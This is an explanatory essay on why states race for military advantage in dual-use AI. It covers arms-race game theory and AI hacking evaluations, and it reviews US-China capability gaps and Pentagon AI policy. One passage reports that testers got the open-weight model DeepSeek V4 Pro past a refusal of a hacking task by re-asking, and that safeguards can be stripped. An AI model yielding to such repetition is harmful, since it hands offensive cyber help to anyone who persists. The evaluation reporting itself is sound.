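# Why states race for military advantage in dual-use AI, and why the race can leave them all worse off

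## What does it mean for states to race, and how can a race hurt everyone in it?

In an AI race between states, each government speeds up its work on artificial intelligence, or takes more risk with it, because it expects a rival to do so. Each believes that AI will shift the balance of military power and does not want the shift to favor its rivals. The subject belongs partly to international relations and partly to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theorists began studying arms races early in the Cold War, and focused on how two states can each act sensibly and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

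Suppose two rival states, A and B, are each developing a model that finds flaws in software and can write either a repair or an attack, depending on the instruction. Each government can keep to a measured pace, patching its own systems and testing each version before it builds the next, or speed up and accept the risk. If A speeds up alone, it can find the holes in B's power grid and army networks while B finds none in A's, and the reverse is true if B speeds up alone. If both hurry, neither gains much on the other, and both live with hastily tested models and attacks on systems that nobody has had time to patch.

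One such model is Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026, reported that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An earlier Anthropic model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. The skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning rather than specific training, and the same progress made the model better at patching flaws. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. The test networks had no active defenders, so it remained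 unclear how the model would fare against a well-guarded ministry.

Dual-use AI serves both civilian and military purposes. A flaw-finding model is a very clear example because defenders and attackers use the same tool. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from it in the long run, but acknowledge that attackers may gain more at first.

A government that hears this about a rival's model has some reason to worry. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, unveiled a tool that he called China's version of Mythos. He warned of "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could scan China's software and critical systems while Chinese companies had nothing comparable, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He estimated that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in base capability,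 but argued that China should start hunting for flaws anyway, "because we cannot afford to wait". Zhou was launching a product, so some of the urgency is salesmanship. But he also sits on China's top political advisory body, and states have long feared holding back while a rival does not.

### Anarchy, and what governments know

A and B could agree to go slowly, but nobody could hold them to it. Companies can take a broken contract to court, which states mostly cannot do. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the lack of an authority above states to enforce their promises, rather than disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, reasoned that because governments keep final control over their own conduct, they cannot guarantee that they will keep their word, and the chance of a breach can block a deal that would leave everyone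 better off. He added that states still make and keep many deals.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that anarchy can leave all states worse off even when all of them would be content to keep things as they are. A policy of restraint that works well if others share it may be disastrous if they do not, and even leaders who mean what they promise cannot bind their successors. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, more than anything else, drives the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

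A government's fears depend on what it thinks AI can do. Its situational awareness is its grasp of how capable AI is becoming and how that could change the balance of power. AsiaOne also reported alarm over Mythos in Washington and other capitals, which suggests that this awareness was growing. The term has a different meaning for military commanders, who use it for an accurate picture of the battlefield, and in AI research, where it means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

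Jervis observed that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Awareness therefore affects a race by changing how leaders rank the possible outcomes. Leaders will want to hurry if they become convinced that the first state to get a powerful model gains a great deal. They may want to slow down if they become convinced that hurried models endanger their owners, provided they can persuade the rival to slow down too.

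### How to read a payoff table

When two states each choose whether to race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes, and a payoff table has a cell for each. A state's payoff is usually labeled T ("temptation") if it races alone, R ("reward") if both hold back, P ("punishment") if both race, and S ("sucker") if it holds back alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R | S, T |
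| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

A chooses the row and B chooses the column, each without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. If A races while B restrains, the outcome is the lower left cell, where A gets T and B gets S.

Everything now turns on how each state ranks the four letters. Suppose that both rank them T, R, P, S from best to worst, and write 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst:

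| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are ranks, so 4 is better than 2 but not twice as good. Oye pointed out that only the order matters when states play once, but the size of the gaps also matters when they expect to play again.

A state's best reply is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the other state does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is therefore A's best reply to either choice, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2.

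That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If A slowed down by itself, its payoff would drop from 2 to 1. The result is also inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. Mutual restraint would give both players 3. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) argues that the United States and China may end up in a stable but inefficient outcome like this one.

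Officials reasoned this way well before game theory existed. Jervis reprinted part of a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line to Seistan, Nicholson wrote, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson still preferred that to letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building the railway.

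Nicholson left out the case in which neither side builds. Jervis thought this strongly biased the analysis, and it did, but including that case would not have settled what Britain should do. By Nicholson's own account, if both sides built railways, Britain would spend a lot of money to be only as secure as before, so it preferred no railways (R) to two (P). Whether it preferred being the only one to build (T) to R depends on whether a railway of its own was worth the price when Russia had none. If it was, building was Britain's dominant strategy and Nicholson's advice stands. If it was not, Britain liked having no railways best, and should have asked how far it could trust Russia not to build.

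An arms race can be wasteful even if no war follows. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) draws its cases from arms races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that ended without war.

### Four games

Each ranking of the four payoffs makes a different game. Four of them come up again and again in writing about arms races.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Nash equilibrium | Is mutual racing inefficient? |
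|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Race | Race | Both race | Yes |
| Assurance game | R, T, P, S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race | Yes |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Race | Restrain | One races, the other restrains | Yes |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Race | Race | Both race | No |

The numbered table shows a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, gives the example of two rival states deciding whether to field autonomous strike drones. Each would most like to be the only one to field them, would settle for a limit on both, and dreads a limit that only it obeys.

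The game originated at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to think about military strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits it to two of them, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row to see whether people would settle into the Nash equilibrium, but the players did not. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, and that the result did not undermine the logic of the single round.

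Albert Tucker added the prisoners later, when he explained the idea to psychologists at Stanford. In his story, a prosecutor tempts two suspects to inform on each other. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appears in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though many accounts credit Tucker with it. Fearon, a political scientist, notes that the game became a common model of the US-Soviet arms race. Lewis Richardson had earlier described arms races with a pair of equations in which each side built arms automatically in response to the other, without making any decisions.

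Trust does not help states in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will restrain itself. Both states can end up racing even if only one of them has prisoner's dilemma preferences. If A has these preferences but B likes mutual restraint (R) best, A will race whatever B does. If B knows this, it will race too, because it prefers mutual racing (P) to restraining itself while A races (S). Both end up with P, although both would have preferred R.

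The assurance game differs only in ranking R above T, so neither state wants to race against a rival that holds back. Writers often call it the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable in which hunters can bring down a deer together but any of them may run off after a rabbit. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of two states with troops on a shared border. Each would gladly pull back to reduce the risk of an accident, but neither will do so alone. The outcome depends on trust. Jervis listed some reasons it can fail: the other side might misunderstand the situation, be unable to control itself, or suspect a third party. Voicing distrust makes things worse, since it gives the other side grounds to expect a defection.

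How much trust is enough depends on the size of the payoffs, and a little algebra brings this out. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain itself. Restraint then pays A on average pR + (1 − p)S, and racing pays pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better bet when

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, A should show restraint only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If restraint while the other side races is much worse, with S = −10, and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to seven-eighths. A government could then prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, think its rival 80 per cent likely to keep to it, and still race. Jervis made the same point with a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing that day. He goes after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends. A state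 that expects an enemy to use a model to break into its power grid is in much the same position.

In chicken, the worst outcome is for both sides to press on. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The usual example among states is a nuclear crisis in which each government wants the other to back down and neither wants war. There is no dominant strategy, because each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. The collision is inefficient, but it is not an equilibrium, because a state that knew its rival would press on would give way. It happens when each side wrongly expects the other to give way. Oye argued that repetition may make a collision more likely, because a driver who expects more contests has reason to protect a reputation for not swerving. Chicken suits a crisis better than a long build-up. Downs and colleagues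 considered it too unstable to describe an arms race that goes on for years, which seems right.

In Deadlock, both states prefer mutual racing (P) to mutual restraint (R). Racing is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the race is efficient. Moving to mutual restraint would make both states worse off by their own preferences, and any other change would hurt at least one of them.

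Deadlock is easy to mistake for a situation in which agreement is possible, as the Soviet-American disarmament talks of 1955 show. By May the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, yet the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified documents that the United States had not wanted an agreement. One unwilling government is enough for deadlock, as Oye noted, since a deal that either side likes less than the race offers no mutual gain. The word "efficient", however, covers only the players. The table leaves out the payoffs to taxpayers who fund the weapons and neighbours who live within range of them, and Evangelista stressed that a government's preference for arming can result from domestic coalitions.

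Two states that are racing could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in an assurance game that failed for lack of trust, or in deadlock, and these look alike from outside. A race alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone has missed a better outcome. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, Wagner argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of the conflicts that scholars explain with them. Oye took this warning seriously and advised anyone who observes a conflict to consider deadlock first, before asking why two states failed to reach a common goal. Ruling out deadlock requires knowing how each government really ranks mutual restraint against mutual racing, and governments do not always tell the truth about that. A government that would rather race can still send a delegation to disarmament talks, as the United States did in 1955.

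## What military advantage could AI give, and how long would a lead last?

How a government ranks the outcomes of a race depends on what it thinks the winner gets. AI could help armed forces break into enemy computers, analyze intelligence, plan faster, guide drones and design better weapons. Researchers have measured AI's hacking ability closely, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran give some idea of what it does for drones and planning. Almost no public evidence shows how much it speeds up weapons research.

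### Breaking into networks

To disable a rival's air defences with a cyberattack, a state has to find a flaw in their software, write code that exploits it, and move through the network to the computers that control them. This can take human experts weeks. An AI model that could do this work alone would let a government attack as many networks at once as it had chips to run copies of the model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder kind simulates a whole network. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish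 it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3.

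The same study tracks the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long human experts need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. It is unclear by how much, because the test suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solve nearly all of them.

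All these networks were weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network and worked with the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

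The models ran without their usual safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that no security team was watching and that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the earlier model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. This finding fits poorly with the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra and that AISI thinks both models deserve, because OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can attack hardened systems without human help. The safest conclusion is that such models can now beat decent corporate security, but that nobody has publicly shown they can beat the best military security.

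Breaking into a system is also only part of an attack, and a state with a better model still has to consider how its victim will respond. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* noted that exploiting flaws is much easier than patching them, which favours the attacker, but it also quoted the security executive Kevin Mandia's view that fear of American retaliation will probably keep hackers from causing blackouts.

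### Intelligence, planning and drones

Armed forces collect far more video, images and intercepted messages than their analysts can review. Software can pick out a tank in a satellite picture, match it with a radio signal from the same place, and pass both to an officer who decides whether to fire. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) gives two American examples: Project Maven, which combines intelligence from different sources, and Lattice, a system from the company Anduril that shortens the time between spotting a target and shooting at it.

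The military gain from AI is mostly speed. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, while people still decided what to shoot. He was describing his own headquarters, and his account doesn't show whether the extra speed led to better choices. Faster planning also lets a staff compare more options before the enemy moves, but the staff can't act on a new plan every hour if fuel and shells arrive once a day.

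The numbers are better for drones. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so many drones lose contact just before they hit. A drone with image-recognition software can fly the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs roughly a fifth as many drones for the same number of hits. But the advantage is hard to keep, because the software is small, the parts are commercial, and the enemy can recover the wreckage. Russia has fielded self-guiding drones too. A lead in frontier models, the large general-purpose kind, gives little advantage in this kind of weapon.

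### From an edge to a decisive advantage

So far these are incremental advantages, which let an army win more often or more cheaply. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014. The best-known argument that AI could provide such an advantage is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

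Aschenbrenner starts with AI that can do AI research. A laboratory with such a system can run a vast number of copies, which build a better system, which builds a better one still. He calls this an intelligence explosion. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period to October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. This is some evidence for the start of an intelligence explosion, although a doubled rate of improvement is still far short of one. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) cites METR's assessment as a sign that powerful AI may come sooner than people thought.

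The next step in the argument is that a small lead grows. If two states are six months apart when the intelligence explosion begins, the leader may have systems far beyond human ability while the follower's are still roughly at human level, so Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive. Nothing like that has happened yet. Chinese models have not fallen more months behind since 2023, but a constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability. When the length of tasks that models could handle was doubling every 8 months, a six-month lead meant handling tasks 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, times as long. With doubling every 4.7 months, the same lead means 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, times as long. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this ratio continuing to rise, which it will if progress keeps speeding up.

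The leader then puts its automated scientists to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in under ten years and compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. With a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, could make a war just as one-sided.

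The step from a lead in AI to a military lead has the least evidence behind it. The closest public measure covers software work. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. But missiles need metal, explosives and test ranges as well as good designs. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots, though people must first build enough robots to start that process, and the country that is behind may catch up in the meantime.

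Armed forces are slow to change, too. Elbaum thinks frontier models are essential to the Pentagon's edge, but grants that access to them is not enough, because the forces must still integrate, test and deploy them. If that takes two years, a six-month lead may be gone before any soldier benefits. The exception is hacking, where a lead can be used sooner because the model is already most of the weapon.

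The Gulf War is also a strange example of decisive advantage, because the coalition destroyed Saddam Hussein's army and he still stayed in power for another twelve years. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, makes the same point with Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where a far stronger United States failed to get the political result it fought for. The post also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and drive off every visitor. That case is less convincing, because industrial countries have little to gain there and have hardly tried. But the wars show that a state can be much stronger than another and still be unable to run it with the effort and losses it is willing to accept.

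Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that winning a race would let a state completely dominate the losers, and conclude that winning may bring less than advocates of racing suppose. Mateusz considers what would follow if they are right. The winner might have more bargaining power, or might expect to win a war with heavy losses, but neither would let it dictate terms. If both sides had armed themselves with AI during the race, they could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with each side more dangerous than before.

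### Could the leader disarm a nuclear rival?

A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities doesn't have to obey that enemy, so a decisive advantage over China or Russia would have to include a way to neutralize their nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought there would be several ways: better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile.

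The idea that technology can expose nuclear forces is older than his essay. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors had already made arsenals easier to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), doubted that AI would make arsenals completely vulnerable. Submarines can hide across whole oceans, launchers can keep moving among decoys, and nuclear states try to isolate their command systems from networks hackers can reach.

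The attacker also has to succeed everywhere at once. If a country has 40 launchers and its enemy has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 40 is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 per cent, assuming the chances are independent. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that they are not, because a sensor able to find one launcher would find the rest. But then one wrong assumption about the sensor could save all 40, and nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real opponent.

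The same arithmetic applies to missile defence. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. Had those missiles carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through would have caused nuclear explosions.

Aschenbrenner's remark that superhuman hacking might shut down an enemy's forces before anyone builds a new weapon has held up better. The Zero Energy result is a step in that direction, though it involved a company network rather than a missile command. A lead of a few months gives no government good reason to think it could disarm a large nuclear power. A lead of several years might, if progress were as explosive as he describes, and nobody can rule that out.

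### How leads wear away

Anthropic's lead in hacking was brief. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in the same month that Mythos Preview appeared, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Hacking skill comes largely from general progress, so a company that catches up in general ability can expect to catch up in hacking without specifically trying to.

States can also copy a strong model through distillation, in which developers put many questions to that model, the teacher, and train a weaker one, the student, to reproduce its answers and reasoning. This avoids much of the costly work of finding patterns in raw data. The developers need only the teacher's answers, which a company sells to anyone with an account, and not its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced,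 for $600, a student with an ability to follow instructions similar to its teacher's. Following instructions is far easier than breaking into a guarded network, so the experiment is weak evidence that distillation can reproduce the abilities of the most advanced models. But Elbaum considers distillation a major reason the gap has narrowed despite American limits on chip exports since 2022, and suggests giving the US military a period of exclusive access to new models before the public can query them.

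Distillation is limited because it requires another model to learn from. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own chips, researchers and data and what comes from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask what the gap between the two countries would look like if American companies slowed down. Chinese progress would also slow to the extent that it depends on copying, but nobody has a good measure of how much of it does.

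Open-weight models spread capability further because their developers publish the weights, which anyone can download and alter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, the testers just asked again a few times. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheaper models did not get as far.

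Theft would be the fastest way for a rival to catch up. Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories had such weak security that China could steal the key algorithms or the model weights and start its own intelligence explosion. This risk weakens his larger argument that a lead could let a state dominate the world, since a single theft could erase the lead. He therefore wanted the laboratories secured first. But a thief would still need enough chips to run as many copies as the original owner, so a state with more computing power would keep some of its advantage.

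### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the US lead differ because people measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates each model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are, then checks the age of the US model with the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only about two months behind. The US agency may have reasons to prefer a large gap, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and kept some private, so its estimate is more credible.

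| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| NIST | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

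The latest estimate is from December 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October with one that Anthropic released in June. The two models did about equally well on three new, better-defended networks, and neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap of four to seven months had broadly held, while the models that anyone can download had become more skilled.

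Percentages make China look closer to the US, but a model can be nearly level on a general ranking and far behind in the abilities a defence ministry cares about. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence figure, and by October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In the same week as the 6 per cent figure, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models, as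 Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro led GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and by December *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index.

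### What the length of a lead does to the game

The first-mover advantage is how much more a state gains by reaching a capability first than by reaching it second. It depends on how much the lead is worth while it lasts and how long that is. A simple model shows how this changes the game between states A and B. Let mutual restraint be worth 0 to each, so R = 0. Racing costs a state k, in money and in risk from hasty models. A state that races alone leads for D months, each worth v to the leader and costing the other state c. If both race, neither gets ahead. Then

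T = vD − k, P = −k, S = −cD,

and the first-mover advantage, leaving aside the cost of racing, is (v + c)D. Racing against a restrained rival pays if vD > k, and racing against a rival that races pays if cD > k. With invented values of v = 1, c = 2 and k = 6, the length of the lead alone changes the game:

| Lead (D) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 0 | −6 | −24 | Prisoner's dilemma |
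| 5 months | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 4 months | −2 | 0 | −6 | −8 | Assurance game |
| 2 months | −4 | 0 | −6 | −4 | Restraint is dominant |

In the assurance game, one extra month of lead can greatly raise the trust a state needs before it holds back. By the formula for trust given earlier, a state facing a four-month lead should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. With a five-month lead, it needs to be more than 80 per cent sure.

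A decisive lead never ends, so vD outgrows any fixed cost of racing. A government that gives Aschenbrenner's argument even a modest chance of being right may therefore race when the ordinary military benefits wouldn't justify it. Copying weakens the incentive to race. If B can wait and still catch up within a few months by distilling A's models, A gains less by racing and B loses less by waiting.

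The model treats every month of a lead as equally valuable, which is too simple. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so four months is plenty of time to break into a great many networks, but very little time to build a fleet of submarine-hunting drones. The same lead could be worth racing for to a government that fears an attack on its power grid, and almost worthless to one that hopes to neutralize its rival's nuclear weapons.

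## Are governments really racing?

American officials call the competition over AI a race, but many scholars disagree. The dispute is partly about terminology, because political scientists define "arms race" fairly strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The rivalry, rather than domestic causes, must drive this growth. The countries must also be of roughly comparable strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other.

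States are therefore in an arms race only if they are rivals, their military effort is growing unusually fast, and each is reacting to the other. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25. Scharre noted that other scholars use different thresholds or give no figure.

The United States and China meet the criterion of rivalry, as Scharre was inclined to accept. Growth and reaction are harder to establish. A state can also race without spending more. If a government stops testing its models before fielding them because it fears that a rival has stopped too, it takes more risk while saving money. Wallace's definition would miss this, so it helps to look at the orders governments give as well as their spending.

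### American orders and American money

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", and that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set world standards and gain economically and militarily. Much of what the plan proposed was domestic, such as cutting red tape and removing mentions of climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks.

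The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went further in its AI strategy (2026), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told his commanders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend, so Hegseth was prepared to field systems that might not quite follow those intentions.

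To act on this judgement, Hegseth ordered that the armed forces get the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and that buyers make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law. He counted testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also started seven projects, each due to show first results within six months. One develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

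This is racing in the sense of taking more risk to go faster. It is less clear whether the US is reacting to China. Hegseth wrote about adversaries in general and did not mention China in the unclassified text, though the classified annex may be more specific. He described the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's own private sector.

The money followed in April. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) asks for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems:

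| Item | Request ($ billion) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Buying drones, supplying and training the units that use them, and defending against enemy drones |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Computing for military AI, from large centres to portable units |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| Pace-setting projects | 0.5 | Extra money for Hegseth's projects |
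| Total | 102.5 | |

Scharre's best-known argument against calling this an arms race was that the sums were too small. He was right about spending in 2021, but would be wrong now on the figures in the 2027 request. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 request comes to 7 per cent of a far larger budget. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since much of the drone money would buy containers, interceptors and training. Without the drone money, the request is still $48.9 billion, nearly ten times the 2020 figure, which is growth of about 38 per cent a year before inflation. The Pentagon's whole request is also up 44 per cent on the 2026 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

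However, the entire $102.5 billion is still only a request. It is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged after the November midterm elections that such a bill was probably no longer possible, and reported that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap. Trump and Hegseth kept pressing for the package, and Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, quoted Hegseth as wanting "$350 billion at a minimum". A week later the committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending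 bill* (2026).

The senators who write the spending bills proposed $1.1 trillion instead. They moved nearly $69 billion from the doubtful package into the ordinary budget and gave priority to missile defence, drones and munitions, which leaves funding for the AI computing centres uncertain. Their total would be roughly 9 per cent above the 2026 level before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. A cap of $1 trillion would mean a small cut from the 2026 level. Whether total American military spending meets the threshold therefore depends on a vote Congress has yet to take.

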